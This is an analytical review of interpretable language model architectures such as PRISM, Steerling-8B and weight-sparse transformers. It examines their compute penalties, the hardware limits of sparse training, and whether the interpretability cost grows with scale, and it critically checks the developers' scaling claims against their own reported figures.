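PRISM, from researchers at Harvard and Guide Labs, explains a prediction by pointing to similar passages in the training data. *Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds, after the last transformer layer, a bank of *prototypes*, which are learned vectors that each represent a cluster of similar contexts. For every token, the model compares its final hidden state with all the prototypes and keeps the closest (32 of 16,384 in the largest model). As with the concepts in Steerling-8B, a token's score is then exactly the sum of a residual and one contribution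 from each chosen prototype, scaled by that prototype's similarity to the hidden state.

One prototype, for example, raises the scores of years such as 1941 and 1945. One of its closest training passages stops where the year America entered the Second World War would come next. Two extra training losses keep the prototypes linked to real text. One pulls each prototype towards the nearest token's hidden state, and the other pulls each hidden state towards its nearest prototype.

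The prototypes make it faster to find the training passages that influenced an output. In a test on a 124-million-parameter model, searching stored prototype records was 470 times faster than a standard method. But only the last step is readable, as in Steerling-8B. Ley and colleagues suggest adding prototypes to earlier layers in future work.

Their results depend heavily on the training data. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, PRISM scored 1.3 points below a matched dense model at 124 million and 350 million parameters, and 2.1 points below at 760 million. At 1.6 billion the gap disappeared, but the PRISM model of that size came from a later run with twice as many prototypes and far fewer active at once, so better settings may explain the improvement.

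On Nemotron-CC, another web collection, the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM model trailed its dense counterpart by 2.4 points after 10 billion tokens. It took 50 billion tokens to reach the score the dense model reached with 10 billion. Each training step ran at 97% of the dense model's speed, so nearly all the extra training time came from running about five times as many steps.

Longer training also brought the prototypes closer to the text they represent. Ley and colleagues measured the average similarity between a token's hidden state and its nearest prototype, with 1 as a perfect match. On Nemotron-CC, the largest model's average rose from 0.888 after 10 billion tokens to 0.984 after 50 billion. When every model had trained on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, the average was 0.954 for the smallest model and 0.865 for the largest. Larger models may therefore need more training before their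 explanations are as well grounded as those of smaller models, even if their predictions are already good.

### The sizes side by side

The table gives the largest model in each family, except for Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse models, where it gives the typical one. The other models have dense weights, so almost all of their parameters are nonzero. The total for the weight-sparse models is calculated from their usual dimensions. A standard transformer layer with hidden dimension *d* has about 12*d*² weights, so eight layers with a hidden dimension of 2,048 have about 400 million.

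| Model | Year | Parameters | Training | What is readable | Reported cost in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU, Elhage and colleagues | 2022 | 50 billion | Same set-up as the dense baseline | Some MLP neurons | None with LayerNorm; without it, like a model 30–50% smaller |
| Weight-sparse, Gao and colleagues | 2025 | About 400 million total; at most tens of millions nonzero | Dataset of 35 billion tokens of Python | Circuits for selected tasks | 100–1,000 times the compute for equal capability |
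| Monet, Park and colleagues | 2025 | 4.1 billion | 100 billion tokens | Experts in every layer | 0.9 points, or 1.7 with worked examples |
| PRISM, Ley and colleagues | 2026 | 1.6 billion | Up to 50 billion tokens | The last step before the output | None on one dataset; about five times the tokens on another |
| Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues | 2026 | 8 billion | 1.35 trillion tokens | The last step before the output | Average score within about 10% of models trained with 2–16 times the compute |

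The last column compares SoLU, Monet and PRISM each with a dense counterpart that had nearly the same training. It compares Steerling-8B with other developers' models, which used more compute and different data, so that figure doesn't isolate the effect of the concept module.

Developers also stopped scaling these models for different reasons. Gao and colleagues ran into a problem with readability. SoLU models kept their performance up to 50 billion parameters but lost most of their advantage in readability. Monet, PRISM and Steerling-8B reached no such limit. Their developers report good results up to the largest size they trained, and probably stopped there mainly because of the cost of training. Whether these designs would work at larger sizes remains an open question, since a 12-billion-parameter SoLU model would have looked just as promising.

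Monet and Steerling-8B both have enough parameters to count as production size, but Monet had far less training than models that people deploy. In Park and colleagues' comparison, more training raised the average benchmark score of OLMoE, an open mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, from 50.2% after 100 billion tokens to 57.1% after 5 trillion. Monet's largest model averaged 51.1% after 100 billion tokens. Of the models in the table, Steerling-8B has the best claim to have reached production size in both parameters and training.

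### The distance to the frontier

A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six operations per parameter per training token. For PRISM's longest run, this gives 6 × 1.6 billion × 50 billion, or about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The largest Monet model comes to about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² FLOP, about 30 times as much as Monet.

As of September 2025, xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run for which the research group Epoch AI had published an estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is roughly 6,600 times the compute of Steerling-8B, 200,000 times that of Monet and a million times that of PRISM. xAI did not build Grok 4 to be interpretable, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale. The estimate is more than a year old, and the gap will be wider if newer models used more compute.

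SoLU came much closer to the frontier of its time. At 50 billion parameters, it was more than a quarter the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Frontier training has since grown enormously, while newer interpretable designs have started again with smaller models.

Madsen and colleagues base their scaling claims on experiments spanning three orders of magnitude of compute. Extending those claims from Steerling-8B to a model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would mean extrapolating across almost four more orders of magnitude.

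## Why weight-sparse training is so expensive, and whether that can change

Gao and colleagues report that their weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of comparable capability. The extra compute is needed because ordinary hardware spends nearly all its time multiplying by zeros, and because the training procedure is slow to find good sparse networks. A chip that skipped every zero would fix only the hardware problem, and Gao and colleagues don't say how much each cause contributes.

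### Multiplying by zero

A weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, a common size in models with several billion parameters, has about 16.8 million entries. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, about 16,800 weights remain, or about four per row. Applying the matrix to one token's vector should then take 16,800 multiplications. But a program that treats it as an ordinary matrix performs all 16.8 million, so the sparse layer requires the same amount of computation as a dense layer of the same width.

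Skipping the zeros is difficult on a GPU, the kind of chip developers use to train nearly all language models. Most of a GPU's arithmetic capacity is in its tensor cores, which only multiply blocks of numbers. For Nvidia's H100, Gao and colleagues cite about 989 trillion operations per second on the tensor cores and about 60 trillion on everything else. To keep the tensor cores busy, a program copies large rectangular tiles of a matrix into fast on-chip memory and reuses each number many times.

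In the example matrix, a tile of 128 by 256 entries would hold about 33 nonzero weights, scattered irregularly. Almost no tiles would be empty, so the program could skip very few, and nearly everything it copied would be zeros. It could instead fetch the nonzero weights one at a time, but then it would lose the reuse and usually couldn't run on the tensor cores.

Gao and colleagues found that the slower cores do become more efficient than tensor cores once fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero. For a rough estimate, suppose that the two take equal time at exactly 1%, and that the slower cores' time falls in proportion to the number of nonzero weights. With 1 weight in 1,000 nonzero, the slower cores would then do a thousandth of the arithmetic of the dense multiplication but take a tenth of the time.

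### What stays dense during training

Training is also hard to speed up because only two of the three multiplications each step needs per weight matrix use the sparse weights. Those two carry activations forward through the layer and error signals back. The third combines activations with error signals to compute the gradient, which measures how the loss would respond to a change in each weight. It produces an entry for all 16.8 million positions in the matrix, including those where the weight is zero. The three multiplications take about the same time when run densely, so even if the first two took no time, the matrix arithmetic would be only three times as fast.

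Most of that gradient never affects the model. But Gao and colleagues keep the largest weights *after* each update, so the software has to compute the update for an empty position to find out whether its new weight is large enough to keep. They suggest approximating this selection, or spreading it over many steps.

The optimiser also stores two *moments* for every position, which are running averages of the gradient and of its square. Training suffered noticeably when Gao and colleagues kept only the most important moments. If one in 1,000 weights is nonzero, a model with a billion nonzero weights would have a trillion positions. Storing a weight, a gradient and two moments for each position, at two bytes per number, would take 8 terabytes. Storing them for only the nonzero weights would take 8 gigabytes, plus space for a list of their positions.

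According to Gao and colleagues, starting dense and removing weights gradually would also take a massive amount of compute at larger scale. This may be easier to avoid, since they reached a similar final loss with schedules that removed weights rapidly in the first few steps. Finding the largest entries also took them a lot of time, because the standard routine sorts them. Searching for a cut-off value instead was much faster.

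The remaining causes lie in the training procedure, so better hardware would not fix them. The procedure leaves many dead neurons, which never activate and so add nothing to the predictions. Gao and colleagues believe that it also explores possible arrangements of connections inefficiently. Both problems mean that the model needs more weights or more training to reach a given loss.

### The price of a GPT-3-level specimen

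Gao and colleagues hope their readable models will reach the level of GPT-3, which took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, according to OpenAI. The table compares 100 and 1,000 times that figure with Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

| Training run | FLOP | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, dense | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Weight-sparse equivalent at 100 times | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 6% |
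| Weight-sparse equivalent at 1,000 times | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 62% |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 100% |

At the lower figure, a frontier developer would have enough compute to train such a model for research. At the upper figure, training would take more than half the compute used for Grok 4 to match the abilities of a 2020 model, and the plan calls for a series of such models. Studying them would also take a lot of compute, because each of the hundreds of pruning searches per task has to run the inefficient model many times.

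The actual figure could be lower, because developers can now match GPT-3 with less compute than OpenAI used in 2020, and the multiplier applies to that smaller amount. It could also be higher, because Gao and colleagues' main scaling experiment covered models with 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights, and nobody knows whether the same multiplier holds for models thousands of times larger. Gao and colleagues doubt they can scale up drastically without further research on efficiency.

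### Faster programs for existing chips

The obvious remedy is a *kernel* (a program that carries out one operation on a GPU) that skips zeros. According to *Unified Static-Dynamic Pruning for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026), traditional sparse kernels mostly target the extremely sparse matrices of scientific computing. Work on language models has focused on much milder sparsity, because removing too many weights from a finished model ruins it. *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current sparse kernels run slower than dense ones at these moderate levels.

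One workaround, Flash-LLM, stores the weights in compressed form and rebuilds dense tiles on the chip. It works with any arrangement of zeros and reduces the data the chip has to move, which is often the bottleneck when a model generates text. But the tensor cores still perform all 16.8 million multiplications, so it would do little to speed up training.

The best recent speed-ups in training come from sparse activations. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models in which more than 99% of MLP neurons are inactive on a typical token, with almost no loss of accuracy. With new kernels, their 2-billion-parameter model processed text 20.5% faster than its dense counterpart and trained 21.9% faster, partly because it could handle larger batches. At 0.5 billion parameters, the sparse model trained slightly slower than the dense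 one.

These gains are small for such extreme sparsity because attention doesn't benefit, and one of the three multiplications in each MLP has to run in full to determine which neurons are active. The method also relies on dense weights. When a neuron is inactive, the kernel skips its entire row or column of weights, which lie in a regular pattern in memory. The zeros in a weight-sparse model don't follow such a pattern, so these kernels would not transfer directly.

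### Putting the zeros in a pattern

The tensor cores in recent Nvidia chips can skip some zeros, but only if the weights follow a *2:4 pattern*, with at least two zeros in every group of four neighbouring weights. This at most doubles the speed.

*Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?* (Qin, 2026) timed the pattern on three generations of GPU. With 8-bit numbers, the pattern made the main matrix multiplications 1.3 to 1.7 times as fast. In a complete system on an H100, a model retrained to fit the pattern read prompts 27% faster than a dense one. *SparseForge* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.40 to 1.44 times for a 7-billion-parameter model. But the benefit depends on the size and shape of the matrices. *SpenseGPT* (2026) measured nearly double the speed on large batches but sometimes a slowdown on small ones. In *Mind the Approximation* (2026), the pattern halved the speed of an image model on an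 H100.

Qin found that storing numbers with fewer bits was faster and more accurate than adding the 2:4 pattern, as long as the chip supported a lower precision. In 2026, two widely used open-source tools for running compressed models dropped 2:4 support because few people relied on it.

Extremely sparse matrices can fit the 2:4 pattern. If the 16,800 nonzero weights in the example were placed at random, probably no group of four in the matrix would contain more than two of them. But the chip would still process half of the 16.8 million positions, nearly all of them zeros. Gao and colleagues tried 2:4 sparsity and gained less than a factor of two, with the clearest benefit when 1% to 50% of the weights were nonzero.

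Stricter patterns could save more, but they restrict the free choice of connections that makes extra width useful in weight-sparse models. One way to measure this freedom is to count the bits, or yes/no answers, needed to specify which weights are nonzero. For the example matrix, the counts are roughly as follows.

| Arrangement of the 16,800 weights | Bits to specify the positions | Connections per neuron |
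|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 190,000 | About 4 on average |
| Blocks of 32 neighbours in a row | 6,000 | 32 for one neuron in eight, none for the rest |
| Four complete diagonals | 43 | 4 |

Arranging the nonzero weights in blocks suits the hardware but gives each neuron either many connections or none. Arranging them along diagonals looks better for interpretability because every neuron has few connections. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) trained small language models this way with up to 90% of weights set to zero, using a kernel that was faster than standard sparse ones. At 90%, its smaller model predicted text less well than one whose nonzero weights could go anywhere. With only four diagonals, training could barely affect which neurons are connected, and nobody has tested whether such a network would have small circuits.

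### Training sparse from the start

Other researchers have worked on the parts of training that stay dense. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) describes *dynamic sparse training*, in which the network is sparse from the first step instead of starting dense, and the software regularly moves some of the connections.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Efficient LLM Training with Dynamic Sparsity*, found that the loss jumped whenever the software added new connections. Their explanation is that a new weight has no moments yet, so the optimiser's usual formula makes its first step too large. With standard settings, the step is

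(1 − 0.9) / √(1 − 0.999) ≈ 3.2

times the learning rate, whereas established weights usually move by less than the learning rate. Treating each new weight as if training had just begun, and raising its learning rate gradually over ten steps, removed the jumps. They also raise the overall learning rate as the network gets sparser, using the same square-root rule as Gao and colleagues.

Their software stores gradients and moments only for the nonzero weights, which would avoid most of the 8 terabytes in the earlier example. It also picks new connections at random, so in principle it doesn't need gradients at empty positions. That could remove the threefold limit on training speed-up, although Xiao and colleagues say that faster training still depends on better kernels and hardware.

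They tested the method with at least 10% of the weights nonzero, a hundred times the density of the most readable models. At 350 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) rose from 21.6 with half the weights nonzero to 25.9 with a tenth. The increase was smaller at 1 billion parameters. With only 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, choosing positions at random may work much less well, because it would mean selecting 16,800 useful positions from 16.8 million. When Xiao and colleagues grouped the weights into blocks of 32 to suit the hardware, perplexity rose by about one point.

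### Experts and specialised chips

Gao and colleagues are also interested in a mixture of experts whose experts are themselves weight-sparse. The router would skip whole experts, which GPUs handle well, and the nonzero weights inside each expert could still lie anywhere. Some evidence suggests that routing makes models easier to interpret. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) found more monosemantic features in models that use a smaller share of their experts at once. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports a similar pattern for whole experts. Its automatic labels were most reliable for Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6% of its experts on each token.

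These experts all have dense weights, and Gao and colleagues propose the weight-sparse version only as future work. It might also do little to close the gap, because many frontier models are already mixtures of experts and routing reduces their compute too.

Chips other than GPUs can handle irregular zeros better. *Leave it to the Specialist* (2025) points to hardware that Cerebras designed for unstructured sparsity, but the paper reports measurements from an ordinary processor (CPU). Removing 90% of a language model's weights made it about four times as fast on the CPU, against a theoretical maximum of ten. This is progress with irregular zeros, but the comparison is with a dense model on the same CPU, which lacks the tensor cores that make dense models so fast on a GPU.

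### How much of the gap is fundamental

Gao and colleagues argue that it is "impossible" for weight-sparse models to match dense ones in kernel efficiency, whatever chip they run on. A dense multiplier can pass numbers through a fixed grid of arithmetic units, but a sparse one needs wiring that can connect any weight to any unit, and that wiring takes up space that could have held more arithmetic units.

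The argument is convincing about how long each multiplication takes, but the total time also depends on how many multiplications a model needs. If each one took a hundred times as long on a sparse chip, the example matrix would still run ten times faster than it does as a dense matrix. To run as fast as a dense model of equal capability, a weight-sparse model would need far fewer nonzero weights than the dense model has. *CAST* (2025) is slightly encouraging, since its 2:4 models clearly outperformed dense models with a similar number of nonzero weights. But half of the weights in those models are nonzero, and the advantage may not hold when only 1 in 1,000 is.

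In the same appendix, Gao and colleagues call the other obstacles, including dense gradients, optimiser moments and the gradual removal of weights, tractable. They chose not to rebuild their software around sparse kernels because that would have slowed their research, so the 100 to 1,000 times figure describes a prototype that nobody has optimised for speed. But measured speed-ups on GPUs have mostly been less than twofold, and the larger ones don't apply to training.

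A tenfold improvement would make a large difference to the plan for specimens. By the same calculation as before, a GPT-3-level model would then take 3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, at most about 6% of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. But a weight-sparse model that competed with the frontier would still need 10 to 100 times as much compute as a dense model of similar capability.

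## Does the cost of interpretability grow with scale?

Nobody knows whether the compute penalty for weight-sparse models, or for any other interpretable design, would rise or fall at larger sizes. A frontier developer could accept a design that always needs 10% more compute than a dense model, but if the penalty grows with each increase in compute, the design might suit a small product model and still be impractical at the frontier.

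A theoretical reason to expect the penalty for interpretability to grow with scale is that dense models may owe much of their efficiency to superposition. If they do, a design that removes superposition gives up more as models get larger. However, Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* calls the penalty from the company's concept module "a fixed tax", based on its own experiments.

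### Why overlapping features could make width pay

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small network much like the toy models that compressed five features into two dimensions. The network compresses a list of *n* features, some common and some rare, into *m* numbers, then approximately rebuilds the list from them. Here *m* corresponds to a language model's hidden dimension, and the loss is the squared error in the rebuilt list. The researchers controlled how many features the network stored by adjusting weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks weights.

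With strong weight decay, the network stores roughly the *m* most common features without overlap and ignores the rest. Nearly all the error then comes from the ignored features, so the loss is proportional to how often they occur:

loss ∝ *p*ₘ₊₁ + *p*ₘ₊₂ + … + *p*ₙ

Here *pᵢ* is the frequency of the *i*-th most common feature. If frequencies fall as 1/*i*^α, with α above 1, this sum falls as 1/*m*^(α−1).

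When the researchers reversed the weight decay, the network stored every feature, in overlapping directions. Each active feature then disturbs the readings of the others, and the squared error depends on the square of the overlap. For ν arrows of length 1 in *m* dimensions, the largest overlap between any two is at least

√((ν − *m*) / (*m*(ν − 1))).

For three arrows in two dimensions, the bound is ½, which equals the overlap in the 120-degree example. When the arrows far outnumber the dimensions, the bound approaches 1/√*m*, and its square approaches 1/*m*. Doubling the width therefore halves the loss. Liu and colleagues found that this holds for a wide range of feature frequencies. If the frequencies drop off very steeply (α above 1.5), the loss falls even faster.

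The difference between the two regimes is large. With α = 1.2, each network's loss changes as follows, relative to its own starting value.

| Width | No overlap | All features overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 100 times | 0.40 | 0.01 |

By this formula, a network without overlap would have to become 100,000 times wider to improve as much as a network with overlap does when it becomes 10 times wider.

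Liu and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in four families of open language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as that feature's arrow. The squared overlaps between rows shrank roughly as 1/*m*. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/*m* raised to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted power of 1. For Chinchilla, a family of models that DeepMind trained to study scaling, they inferred a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

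The match is good, but it doesn't prove that superposition causes the scaling. Tokens are a poor stand-in for internal features such as sarcasm, and the output matrix is only part of the network. A different toy model also produces a 1/*m* law, because many parameters serve the same function and their independent errors average out. Liu and colleagues reply that this explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. Their evidence on language models also comes from networks that were already trained, so it doesn't show what would happen if training kept a language model from superposing its features.

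The theory also covers only width. Liu and colleagues note that developers going from 70 billion to 700 billion parameters seem to have added mostly depth, and they expect a different source of loss to become important in that range. They recommend encouraging superposition, which is the opposite of what a designer of readable neurons would want.

### Which designs should pay more

The theory predicts that any design that gives each feature its own unit will face a greater penalty as models grow. Softmax linear units without the extra LayerNorm fit this prediction, with a greater penalty in larger models. Weight-sparse models can make room for more features by growing wider without adding nonzero weights, but this advantage has only been measured in small models.

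It is much less clear that the theory applies to Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues write that the concept module "sidesteps superposition by construction" because each concept has its own learned vector. Researchers therefore don't have to recover the directions afterwards, but the directions still overlap. The module has 134,928 concept vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so by the formula above at least two must overlap by 0.015 or more. The 101,196 unknown concepts are more crowded because, to save memory, the team built their vectors from a shared set of 256 directions, which forces at least two of them to overlap by 0.06 or more.

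The transformer layers before the module can also use superposition. And because the residual restores whatever the concepts miss, the output layer of the finished model receives the same hidden state as it would without the module. A small penalty that stays constant with scale would therefore be compatible with the theory. It would show that a developer can add a readable layer with little penalty to a network that still relies on superposition. This is a weaker result than making the whole network readable without a growing penalty.

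Removing the residual would be a harder test. When Madsen and colleagues tried this at about 1.5 billion parameters, the loss was higher from the start and stayed higher, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. They did not know how this gap would compound at larger scale, and their scaling experiments measure the effect on performance only for the more lenient design, which keeps the residual.

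### The Guide Labs experiment

Madsen and colleagues compared next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they chose four compute budgets. At each budget they trained models of four to six sizes, giving the larger ones fewer tokens so that total compute stayed about the same. A curve through the results for each budget shows which model size would give the lowest loss. A straight line through the lowest losses from a family's four budgets, on logarithmic axes, shows how quickly the best achievable loss falls as compute increases.

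The compute budgets listed for the experiments span a factor of about 17 without the module (6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP) and about 31 with it (10¹⁹ to 3.09 × 10²⁰ FLOP), although the experiments are described as covering three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these budgets.

The budgets for concept models start higher because the concept module is too large relative to the smallest networks. Every model has the same library of concepts, so the module grows only in proportion to the hidden dimension, while the transformer grows with the number of layers times the square of the hidden dimension.

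| Transformer parameters | With the module | Module's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 82.8 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 190.5 million | 55% |
| 401 million | 540 million | 26% |
| 1.51 billion | 1.72 billion | 12% |
| 5.69 billion | 6.01 billion | 5% |

In Steerling-8B the share is about 4%, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that it would be below 1% at frontier scale with the same library. Their formula for compute puts the module at about two-thirds of the arithmetic per token in the smallest model but only about 3% in Steerling-8B. This solidly supports one part of the claim, that the direct overhead of running the module becomes negligible with scale. The overhead could grow again if developers expand the library, which Madsen and colleagues hope will reach millions of concepts.

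The harder question is whether the module makes the rest of the network learn less well. The fitted exponents are the main evidence. The loss exponent shows how fast the best loss falls with compute, and the size exponent shows how fast the best model size grows. The irreducible loss is the level that the loss would approach with unlimited parameters and data. It comes from a separate formula fitted to all the runs in a family:

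loss = irreducible loss + *A*/parameters^α + *B*/tokens^β

The brackets give 90% intervals. Losses are in nats, a unit in which an increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%.

| Family | Loss exponent | Size exponent | Irreducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.503 to 0.551) | 1.857 (1.522 to 1.928) |
| Next-token with module | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.580 to 0.698) | 1.193 (0.490 to 1.587) |
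| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.541 to 0.707) | 2.658 (1.950 to 2.839) |
| Diffusion with module | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.942 (0.137 to 2.471) |

The last family has two size exponents because Madsen and colleagues give 0.686 in the text of an appendix and 0.503 in the same appendix's table. A next-token model's loss is not comparable with a diffusion model's, because the diffusion loss is an estimate that depends on how it is calculated.

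### Why the fits don't settle the question

The fitted slopes are steeper for models with the module than for those without it. With ten times the compute, the best loss of next-token models falls by 14.9% with the module and 12.9% without it. For diffusion models, it falls by 15.3% with the module and 11.5% without it. The 90% intervals do not overlap in either pair. This conflicts with the summary of the work by Madsen and colleagues, who write that models with and without the module improve with "the same slope and a small constant gap". The technical report describes the fixed offset as a shift in the exponents, but when two exponents differ, the gap between the losses changes with scale.

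Madsen and colleagues explain that the concept library handicaps the smallest interpretable models, which raises their losses and makes the improvement with scale look steeper. They sensibly don't take the slopes at face value, which would imply that the interpretable models eventually overtake the ordinary ones, a stronger result than Guide Labs claims.

That explanation also makes it hard to rule out a loss penalty that grows with scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the oversized library adds 0.20 nats to the loss at the smallest budget and 0.05 at the largest, while some other effect of the module adds 0.05 at the smallest and 0.15 at the largest. The total gap would shrink from 0.25 to 0.20 nats even though the second effect had tripled. The experiment could not distinguish this case from one in which no part of the gap grows. Growing the library with the model, or comparing only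 models in which the module is a small share, would separate the two effects.

The irreducible losses are another reason not to read too much into the fits. For next-token models, adding the module lowers the fitted value from 1.857 to 1.193. This drop more likely reflects how the formula fits the small models' handicap than a real gain. A real gain of that size would mean that, with unlimited resources, an interpretable model would have about half the perplexity of an ordinary one, and a layer near the output could not make text that much more predictable. The wide intervals also show that the data constrain the value poorly.

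Madsen and colleagues also used the small diffusion models with the module to predict the loss of Steerling-8B. The formula with an irreducible loss gave 2.61 nats, and the measured loss was 0.11 nats higher, at 2.72. This is a good forecast for a model so much larger. If loss kept falling at the rate seen in the small models, closing the gap would take about 1.8 times the compute. The 8B run also differed from the small ones in its data and in how it masked tokens, which may explain some of the error.

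The straight-line fit did much worse. It predicted about 2.25 nats, an error of 0.47. The loss exponents in the table also come from straight-line fits, so the steep improvement they show for concept models did not continue up to 8 billion parameters.

Even a perfect forecast would show only that a concept model's loss is predictable. Measuring the module's effect on loss requires comparing Steerling-8B with the same model trained without the module, which Madsen and colleagues did not train. The fits can't replace that comparison. They put the irreducible loss for plain diffusion models at 2.658, which would implausibly place Steerling-8B within about 0.06 nats of the best loss any of them could ever reach.

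Pretraining Steerling-8B took 320 A100 GPUs about 21 days, or roughly 161,000 GPU-hours, and training the missing model needed for a fair comparison would take nearly as much again. Until someone trains it, the direct comparison stops at about 10²⁰ FLOP, a five-millionth of the estimated training compute of Grok 4.

### Do the explanations improve with scale?

Guide Labs also claims that models become easier to understand as they grow. In the small models, all four of its interpretability measures improved with compute, on both next-token and diffusion models. The trends were noisy, with compute alone explaining between 49% and 75% of the variation. When Madsen and colleagues fitted parameters and tokens separately, the share rose to between 62% and 94%.

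The second fit shows that the measures depend on different resources. Larger models are better at detecting concepts and at separating known from unknown ones, while more training text brings concept vectors closer to the words that match their names. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* concludes that no single split of a compute budget is best for all four measures. A developer who chooses the split with the lowest loss may therefore give up some interpretability.

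Both fits also give predictions for Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues compare with the model after mid-training.

| Measure | Better | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.157 | 0.624 | 1.550 |
| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
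| Known concept alignment (1 to 5) | Higher | 3.870 | 3.967 | 3.770 |

The predictions for contribution and alignment are fairly close. The match on concept loss means little, because a model that ignored the text would score about the same. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B did better than expected on independence loss, which is true relative to the prediction from compute. But the fit that better described the small models predicted 0.624, and the measured value was about two and a half times that.

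The independence loss is also hard to compare across model sizes because it depends on how large the known and unknown parts are, as well as how strongly they are correlated. Halving the size of both parts would cut the loss sixteenfold. Still, the small diffusion models had values of roughly 5 to 20 at the end of training, so the improvement at 8 billion parameters is probably real.

How far the improvement will continue is less certain. In the fit to compute, alignment levels off at 3.92 out of 5, slightly above Steerling-8B's score, but the interval around that limit runs from about 3.8 to the maximum of 5. The small models' results are therefore consistent both with explanations that have almost stopped improving and with explanations that will become nearly perfect.

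### What the benchmarks can show

Steerling-8B has no 8-billion-parameter twin, so the remaining evidence on its capability is how it compares with other developers' models. Madsen and colleagues used seven benchmarks for the base model and six for the version trained on instructions. The table adds an average that excludes GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems.

| Model | Compute relative to Steerling-8B | Base average | Base average without GSM8K | Average after instruction training |
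|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | About 2 | 48.2 | 54.0 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | About 2 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | About 2 | 61.8 | 60.4 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | About 4 | 67.3 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | About 5 | 60.4 | 62.8 | Not compared |
| LLaMA3 8B | About 16 | 60.0 | 61.9 | 55.4 |

Steerling-8B scores about 6 points, or 11%, below the 57.8 average of the six other base models, and nearly 16 points below the best of them. It scores higher than LLaMA2 and DeepSeek but 10 points lower than LLaDA, which used about the same compute as those two. LLaDA is therefore an exception to Madsen and colleagues' claim that Steerling-8B is ahead of the models trained with comparable compute.

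Steerling-8B's lead over LLaMA2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from GSM8K, on which it scored 44.4 against their 13.1 and 17.4. Its score was 14.0 before mid-training. The team then added a large amount of maths to the training data, so the lead reflects the data more than the architecture. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B has the lowest average in the table.

LLaDA is the closest to a fair comparison because it is also a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, so diffusion alone can't explain why Steerling-8B is behind. The gap varies widely by subject. The two models are almost equal on HellaSwag, and Steerling-8B is ahead on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. LLaDA's lead comes mostly from maths and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Madsen and colleagues say that only slightly more than 100 billion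 of their 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were maths or code. Differences in data could plausibly explain much of the gap, so the comparison doesn't show that the module is responsible.

The comparison also does not show that the module does not hurt performance. The three models with about twice the compute of Steerling-8B differ from one another by up to 13.6 points, and OLMo 2 outperformed LLaMA3 while using a quarter of the compute. Choices about data and training affect scores by more than the few points the module might take off. Most of the other models' scores also come from their developers' reports, where the testing conditions may differ.

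Steerling-8B compares less well after instruction training. It falls behind DeepSeek, and LLaDA's lead grows to 21 points, although this comparison uses a different set of benchmarks. These scores matter more to a developer choosing a model to deploy. The weak result could be due to the instruction data and methods as much as the architecture, because the team used only supervised examples while also applying the interpretability losses.

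### Problems that appeared only at full size

Madsen and colleagues tested most of their design choices on models of about 1.5 billion parameters before starting the 8B run, but some of those choices still failed.

The team used a schedule that raised the typical share of blanked-out tokens from 20% to 80% during training. In the small test, this gave a slightly lower loss than choosing the share at random. In the full run, scores on MMLU and on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, peaked around the midpoint and then fell. The final MMLU score was 29.8%, about a quarter below its peak, while guessing would give 25%.

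The team tested the suspected cause by training the final checkpoint on another 10 billion tokens. MMLU rose to 41.6% with a random share of blanks but fell to 28.0% with heavy blanking. The full mid-training run raised MMLU to 46.4%. The problem came from the diffusion training, not the concept module, but it shows that the choice that works best in a small experiment can be the wrong one for a large model.

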